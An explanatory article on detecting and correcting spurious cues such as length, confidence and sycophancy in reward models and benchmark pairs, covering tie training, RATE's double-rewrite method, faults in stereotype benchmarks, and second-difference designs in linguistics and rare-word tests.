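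These experiments used penalties and corrections to the reward, not ties. Ties don't directly penalise useful length, because a pair in which the longer answer is better isn't a tie. But the arithmetic shows that ties can also strengthen a second cue. Suppose preferred answers lead by 0.3 on average in both length and confidence, and neither cue is related to quality. Let the average squared difference be 1 for each cue and the average product of the two differences be 0.5. Now suppose we add one tie for every four ordinary pairs.

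| Ties added | Weight on length | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Length differs by 2 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Both differ by 2, in unrelated directions | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Ties that vary only in length make the model rely more on confidence, which can still predict some of what length used to predict. Ties that vary in both length and confidence reduce the model's reliance on both, which is a reason to use varied ties rather than ties aimed at a single cue.

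Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the outcome also depends on which answers the language model writes after training on the repaired reward. They recommend training a model on that reward, or using the reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed had enough evidence of this kind to show that it worked.

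### Which repairs need a list of cues?

A length penalty obviously requires someone to have identified length as the problem. So do ties made by deleting emojis or changing lobby sizes. The other methods replace this knowledge with a different assumption:

| Method | What one needs instead of a list of cues |
|---|---|
| Ties chosen by annotators | Reliable judgements that two answers are equally good |
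| Answers to other prompts | Cues that don't depend on the prompt |
| Style-debiased DPO | A reliable check of the facts, and a constant style difference |

Ties from annotators are the most general of these, since they reduce the weight on any cue that differs between the tied answers. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* suggests that some companies already let annotators mark answers as equally good but then discard those pairs. A language model could also produce ties by changing an answer in many ways without changing its quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a related method in which a language model rewrites answers to produce neutral pairs that vary in spurious attributes.

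But a cue can also mislead whoever decides that two answers are equal. Suppose a plain answer is better than a flattering one by 1 unit of quality, the flattery also amounts to 1 unit, and a judge calls the two answers equally good. Training on this tie pushes the model towards giving both answers the same score, which requires equal weights on flattery and quality. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, and the reply concedes that ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. Ties can still help if they come from more careful judges than the ordinary labels do.

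Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a robot that should pick up a large box, when every training pair shows a large red box and a small blue one. No reweighting of these pairs can separate size from colour, but a rater can say that size was the reason. Their method trains the reward model to predict the choice from features related to that reason. It was up to 1.5 times as accurate as other methods when conditions changed, though the tests involved robots rather than text. The rater has to know why they prefer something but doesn't have to list every irrelevant feature.

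In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce spurious signals without adding or reweighting preference pairs. They split a reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. Training discourages the non-causal part from predicting people's preferences. They report that the model is less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But if length predicts preferences in the training data, this objective alone pushes length out of the non-causal part and possibly into the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, but it can't distinguish a useful predictor from a spurious one when both predict the same choices.

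## How can one check a pair and correct for what the edit changed?

Training on ties makes a model less sensitive to flaws in its preference pairs. Researchers can also look for flaws in the pairs themselves, most simply by reading them, though readers can miss some. Another approach is to measure what an edit changed by accident and subtract that too, which gives a second difference (the difference between two paired differences).

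### What readers find

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, read samples from four benchmarks that test language software for stereotypes. Crowd workers wrote most of the material for two, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Each pair contrasts a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A score of 50 per cent is supposed to mean no bias. The paper's title refers to a StereoSet item about race that begins "I really like Norweigan salmon". Researchers wrote the sentences in the other two benchmarks, WinoBias and Winogender, to test whether a program links "he" and "she" to occupations by gender.

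Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults, then labelled about 100 tests from each set.

| Benchmark | No listed fault | No fault, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentences after a context | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, items that need world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, items that need only grammar | 38% | 48% |
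| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The basic faults include typos, mismatched grammar or length, a change of topic, and several changes at once. Correcting all of them would still leave at least 90 per cent of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items with a more serious fault. Some of these more serious faults concern what a pair is meant to measure. For example, one CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one, which has nothing to do with any disadvantaged group.

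Other faults are unshared differences or interactions, which subtraction does not remove. An in-house editor counted each kind of fault in the same samples. For each kind, the table gives the highest count on any benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Highest count per 100 or so |
|---|---|---|
| Several changes at once | "He is Asian and nerdy" / "She is white and outgoing" | 16 (CrowS-Pairs) |
| Groups or traits of different kinds | "lawyers" / "black people" | 39 (StereoSet, single sentences) |
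| One version makes little sense | Vince was "poor" / "rich", so he had very little money | 10 (CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias) |
| One group usually goes unmentioned | "gay man" / "straight man" | 11 (CrowS-Pairs) |

A model may score "poor" higher in the sentence about Vince simply because it has learned what "rich" means. In another pair, a construction worker's wheelbarrow or wheelchair gets stuck in the gravel. "Wheelbarrow" fits better with construction and gravel, whatever the model has learned about disabled people. In both pairs, the changed word interacts with the rest of the sentence, so the effects of the shared words don't cancel.

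Blodgett and colleagues treat the counts as lower bounds, because some faults are easy to overlook. A reader who checks pairs one at a time will also miss patterns across them. In CrowS-Pairs, the less stereotyped sentence often names white people by default. A partial search found "poor" changed to "white" 18 times and "Jew" changed to "white" 12 times. If a model has a general preference for or against the word "white", all those pairs will shift the score in the same direction.

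CrowS-Pairs partly corrects for how common the group words are by scoring the rest of the sentence given the group word. But this correction can hide useful information, such as a general preference for sentences with male pronouns.

### Edits that look right one at a time

A set of pairs can also mislead when every pair looks fine. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) considers a hypothetical classifier that should predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. An editor writes a second version of each review with the opposite opinion and keeps the helpfulness label. Nine in ten reviewers write in a tone that matches their opinion. The rest are sarcastic, and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

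When the editor sees a positive review, they assume the reviewer liked the product and write a negative version. If likes and dislikes are equally common, this assumption is right 90 per cent of the time. But a sarcastic reviewer would have sounded neutral if they had held the opposite opinion. Training on the edited pairs teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative tones alike, but a neutral tone may still affect its prediction.

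Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely context never make a classifier ignore more than correct edits would, and can make it ignore less. But their example works only if the training data contain few or no neutral reviews. In that example, only a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product would write a neutral review, so an editor who knew this would pair it with a positive version, adding the link that edits based on the most likely context leave out. Mouli and colleagues recommend suggesting several plausible contexts to the editor, including less likely ones.

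### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the side effects of an edit without having to list them. It estimates how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as length or sentiment. If a language model rewrites an answer to change that attribute, the difference between the two scores also reflects anything else the rewrite changed. GPT-4o, which the paper used for the rewriting, corrects typos even when told to change only the attribute.

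One of their tests measures the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite began "It was great", without the typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

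The method always subtracts the version without the attribute from the version with it. For an answer that originally has the attribute,

effect = score(rewritten twice) − score(rewritten once)

and for an answer that originally lacks it,

effect = score(rewritten once) − score(rewritten twice)

Reber and colleagues average these effects over each group of answers, then combine the two averages, weighting each by the size of its group. The separate averages are also useful because making a helpful answer unhelpful may change its score more than making an unhelpful one helpful.

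For an answer that has the attribute, one can also write the estimate as a second difference:

twice − once = (original − once) − (original − twice)

The first bracket contains the effect of the attribute and the side effects of rewriting. The original and the twice-rewritten version both have the attribute, so the second bracket contains only side effects. In the example, both brackets are −2.0. The second bracket also helps check the rewriter, because it should be close to zero if the rewriter changes only the attribute. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of answers from a collection of conversations and then restored it, the scores did not return to their original distribution. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same correction in their tests for jargon and other features, rewriting each edited answer to produce a new baseline.

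#### The two assumptions

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of two parts. A depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic. B depends on features that rewriting may alter, such as spelling. With B₁ for the value after one rewrite and B₂ for the value after two,

twice − once = A(with attribute) − A(without attribute) + B₂ − B₁

The side effects cancel on average if B₁ and B₂ have the same average. Reber and colleagues therefore assume that the errors have the same distribution in both directions, so that GPT-4o is equally likely to correct typos whether it makes a text positive or negative. They also assume that the score is a sum like this, with no interaction between the attribute and the features that rewriting alters. Under these assumptions, they prove that the estimate is right on average. They present the proof only as evidence that the method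 can work, since real rewriters and reward models may not meet the conditions.

The first assumption is stricter than it sounds, because formally it requires that the spelling after a rewrite not depend on the spelling before it. Suppose a rewriter corrects half the typos each time and each typo lowers the score by 0.25 points. A review with eight typos has four after the first rewrite and two after the second. If the review has the attribute, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an error of −1 point, and comparing the two rewrites still leaves an error of +0.5 points.

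#### Tests with a known answer

A single rewrite can give the right average by luck. Suppose there are as many reviews with the attribute as without it, and typos are equally common in both groups. Correcting the typos then lowers the apparent effect in one group and raises it by the same amount in the other, so the errors cancel, as in ordinary counterbalancing. To test the second rewrite properly, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the plain comparison of original reviews and the single-rewrite estimate both became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

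In another test, they treated DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, as a reward model. The length of a review should have little effect on its output. They selected about 9,000 film reviews at a time, varying the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 to 100 per cent, with the opposite share among negative reviews. The plain comparison was highly sensitive to this correlation between length and sentiment. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. The second rewrite therefore helped, but much less than the first.

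They also varied how strongly helpfulness correlated with complexity in a data set of rated answers. The estimated effect of helpfulness rose with the correlation in the plain comparison but stayed nearly constant when they used two rewrites. The true effect is unknown, and a constant estimate could still be wrong. If the rewriter made the same mistake every time it made an answer more helpful, the estimate would be too high or too low by the same amount at every correlation.

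#### How much of the length bias is real?

Reber and colleagues applied the double-rewrite method to several leading reward models. Plain comparisons gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than this method did, and smaller effects of sentiment. The researchers suggest that "length bias" in reward models may mainly be an artefact of plain comparisons.

For example, one answer in their appendix explained the controls of first-person shooter games in careless lower-case prose and scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147. Most of the gain must have come from something other than length, such as tidier writing. They also print eight randomly chosen answers from the same data set. Averaged over these, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers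 are too few for a firm estimate, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The finding also affects how one judges attempts to fix a reward model. The company NCSOFT designed one of the reward models to reduce biases in another, including its supposed preference for length. The double-rewrite estimate shows a smaller improvement than the plain comparison does, and it suggests that the new model may penalise complexity.

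The result depends on how the rewriter makes an answer longer. A reward model might score an answer lower for padding and higher for useful detail, though both add words, so it is too early to conclude that length doesn't affect reward models' scores.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction partly determines what they measure, and they recommend reading samples of the rewrites. They found, for instance, that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. Some texts also have no clear value for the attribute being changed, such as sentiment. One answer asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two sentiment rewrites, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

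#### When a second rewrite makes the estimate worse

The side effects don't cancel if they depend on the direction of the edit. In every pair of rewrites, the version with the attribute comes from an edit that adds it, and the version without comes from an edit that removes it. The bias is therefore

bias = average side effect of adding − average side effect of removing

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.5 extra points for having a list, and length doesn't affect the score. The original answers have no lists, and half of them are long. The rewriter adds a list whenever it lengthens an answer and removes the list whenever it shortens one.

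| Original answer | Bias with one rewrite | Bias with two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | +0.5 |
| Short | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.5 |

With one rewrite, the long originals are compared with shortened versions, and neither group has a list. Adding a second rewrite doubles the bias, because every long version then has a list and no short version does.

Some evidence suggests that errors depend on whether an edit adds or removes a trait. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini add traits to some answers and remove them from others, using 50 pairs of answers. Two language models rated each edit from 1 to 10, giving high ratings to edits that made the intended change and little else. With a plain instruction, edits that added a trait averaged 9.38 and 9.44 with the two judges, while edits that removed one averaged 7.97 and 8.43. Removing a trait may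 be harder because it can be spread throughout an answer.

The gap shrank when He and colleagues first checked that the trait was clearly present in one answer and weak or absent in the other, and then pointed the editor to the relevant passages. Average ratings were then 9.60 and 9.49 for additions, and 9.32 and 9.19 for removals. These ratings don't measure whether the errors would change a reward model's score. The researchers also always added traits to the answer with the lower reward, so additions and removals used different answers, and some of the original gap may come from the texts. Still, locating the relevant passages first seems a sensible precaution for anyone who rewrites twice.

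An interaction causes a different problem. Suppose positive sentiment raises the score by 1 point in a cleanly written review but by only 0.2 in one full of typos. If the rewriter always corrects the typos in both rewrites, the method gives an effect of 1, which is correct for clean reviews but five times too large for the originals with typos. Comparing the two rewrites would not reveal the error, since their spelling is equally good.

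### Two-by-two designs in linguistics

Linguists use second differences to test whether a model connects two distant parts of a sentence. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the verb "devoured" has no object after it. Linguists call the empty place a gap, and "what" is the filler that makes it acceptable. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, tested this relationship with sets of four sentences:

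| | With "that" | With "what" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (ungrammatical) |
| Gap | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. (ungrammatical) | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

They measured surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability to base 2. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The sentences in the bottom row form a minimal pair, and a model should find "at sunrise" less surprising after "what". But it might do so merely because "what" makes those words more likely in any sentence. The top row measures this general effect, since there the object is present in both sentences. Writing S for surprisal, the second difference is

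[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)]

The general effect of "what" is in both brackets, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The general oddness of a missing object is in both terms of the second bracket, so it cancels there. The result is positive if the model expects "what" and a gap to occur together.

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The second difference was clearly positive whether the gap was the subject, the object or the indirect object. Lengthening the subject put up to 12 extra words between the filler and the gap, and on average 86.4 per cent of the measurements across these experiments were positive. A 5-gram model scored exactly zero. A single minimal pair has no such baseline, because a 5-gram model can easily prefer one of the two sentences for the wrong reason.

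They then added another difference to study islands, which are parts of a sentence where English doesn't allow a gap. One can say "I know what Alex said that your friend devoured at the party", but replacing "that" with "whether" makes the sentence ungrammatical. A model might give the version with "whether" a low probability simply because the sentence is unusual, so they calculated the second difference for each version and compared the two. If a model has learned the restriction, the link between "what" and the gap should be weaker inside the island.

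It was weaker for several kinds of island, including clauses that begin with "after" or "while". Neither model learned that English treats a gap inside a subject differently from one inside an object. For "whether" islands, the larger model showed a clear effect compared with both kinds of acceptable sentence, but the smaller model showed one only compared with sentences without "that", such as "what Alex said your friend devoured".

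Later work still uses the four sentences but doesn't always reduce them to a single score. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two brackets separately, because most of the second difference may come from one of them. For example, brackets of 4 and 0 bits give the same score as brackets of 2 and −2. In the first case, "what" makes an object more surprising to the model but doesn't make a gap less surprising. In the second, it does both, so the model has learned both halves of the relationship.

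*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) again uses surprisal from the smaller of the two LSTMs and replicates its baseline results with GPT-2. It also compares the LSTM with versions trained on extra examples of particular constructions.

### Swapping words between two sentences

A second difference can also cancel the frequency of the words. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, wanted to test what small language models know about rare words. They had Llama 3.1 405B write sentences with words from two training collections, of 10 million and 100 million words. They then paired the sentences and swapped the target words, which gives a quadruplet:

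- The cat is sleeping on the mat.
- The boat is sailing on the sea.
- The boat is sleeping on the mat.
- The cat is sailing on the sea.

Each target word appears once in a sensible sentence and once in a silly one, and so does each context. Suppose a model gives "cat" a log-probability of −8 and "boat" −10 because "cat" is more common. The rest of the sentence contributes −12 if it describes sleeping on the mat and −15 if it describes sailing on the sea, and the model subtracts 1 if the word doesn't fit the context.

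| Context | Sensible sentence | Silly sentence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping on the mat | −8 − 12 = −20 | −10 − 12 − 1 = −23 | +3 |
| Sailing on the sea | −10 − 15 = −25 | −8 − 15 − 1 = −24 | −1 |
| Average | | | +1 |

The first pair makes the model look better than it is, because the sensible sentence also has the more common word. In the second pair, the frequency of "cat" outweighs the model's penalty for a word that doesn't fit. Averaging the two gaps cancels the frequencies and leaves 1, the size of that penalty. Subtracting the advantage of "cat" over "boat" at sea (+1) from its advantage on the mat (+3) gives a second difference of 2, and halving it gives the same result.

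Algayres and colleagues count how often a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, rather than averaging the gaps. A model that relied only on word frequencies would get one pair right and one wrong, so frequency can't push its score above 50 per cent. But the model in the table also scores 50 per cent, although it has learned something about cats and boats. Both methods prevent a model from passing on frequency alone, but the second difference can also reveal knowledge too weak to overcome a difference in frequency.

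They used the same design for semantic pairs like this one, for inflected forms ("sleep" and "sleeping") and for agreement ("The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze"). For the semantic pairs, they chose both words from the same frequency range. To check whether each quadruplet was solvable, they gave a language model one sentence from the training text with the target word replaced by "blick", and had it choose which of the two new sentences used "blick" correctly.

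To see whether the swap mattered, Algayres and colleagues repeated the analysis with simple pairs. One would expect models to do worse on rare words, and with quadruplets they usually did:

| Correlation between word frequency and accuracy | Simple pairs | Quadruplets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic pairs, 10 million words | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Inflected forms, 10 million words | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Agreement, 10 million words | −0.18 | 0.88 |
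| Inflected forms, 100 million words | −0.34 | 0.92 |

The swap mattered for the inflected forms and agreement, where the two words could differ greatly in frequency, but made almost no difference to the semantic pairs, whose words already had similar frequencies. One would expect this if the swap cancels the effect of frequency.

A quadruplet doesn't show why a word fits its context. A model may score a sleeping cat higher because it has learned about animals, or because "cat" and "sleeping" often occur together. The second difference keeps both effects, because both are interactions between the word and its context. Swapping words would therefore cancel the rarity of "wheelchair" in Blodgett and colleagues' example, but not the stronger link between wheelbarrows and gravel.

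### What a second difference costs

Each extra subtraction usually adds noise. If four measurements have independent errors with variance v, the difference between two of them has variance 2v, and a second difference has variance 4v. The standard error is then about 1.4 times as large, so one needs twice as many items for the same precision. Comparing two second differences, as in the study of islands, doubles the variance again. The smaller LSTM's results for "that" against "whether" had p-values of 0.052 and 0.071 with 24 sets of sentences. That model may have learned the restriction only weakly, or the test may have been too noisy to detect it. Quadruplets offset some of the added noise because the effect of fit appears in both gaps, so the signal doubles along with the variance.

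Reber and colleagues describe their own solution as introducing "more noise". Suppose each rewrite changes a score by the same bias b plus a random amount with a standard deviation of s, and that b points the same way in every comparison. With n answers, one rewrite has an average squared error of b² + s²/n. A second rewrite removes b but adds another random amount, for an error of 2s²/n. It is therefore worthwhile if

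b > s / √n

With 400 answers and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the second rewrite is worth doing if the bias is larger than 0.025 points. For large samples, noise is therefore rarely a good reason to stop at one rewrite. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

Additivity is harder to ensure because it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.4 after "that" and 0.2 after "what" when the object is present, and 0.04 and 0.02 when there is a gap. In both cases "what" halves the probability, which adds 1 bit of surprisal, so the second difference in surprisal is zero. But the probability drops by 0.2 with the object and by 0.02 with the gap, so the second difference in probability is 0.18, which a researcher would interpret as an interaction.
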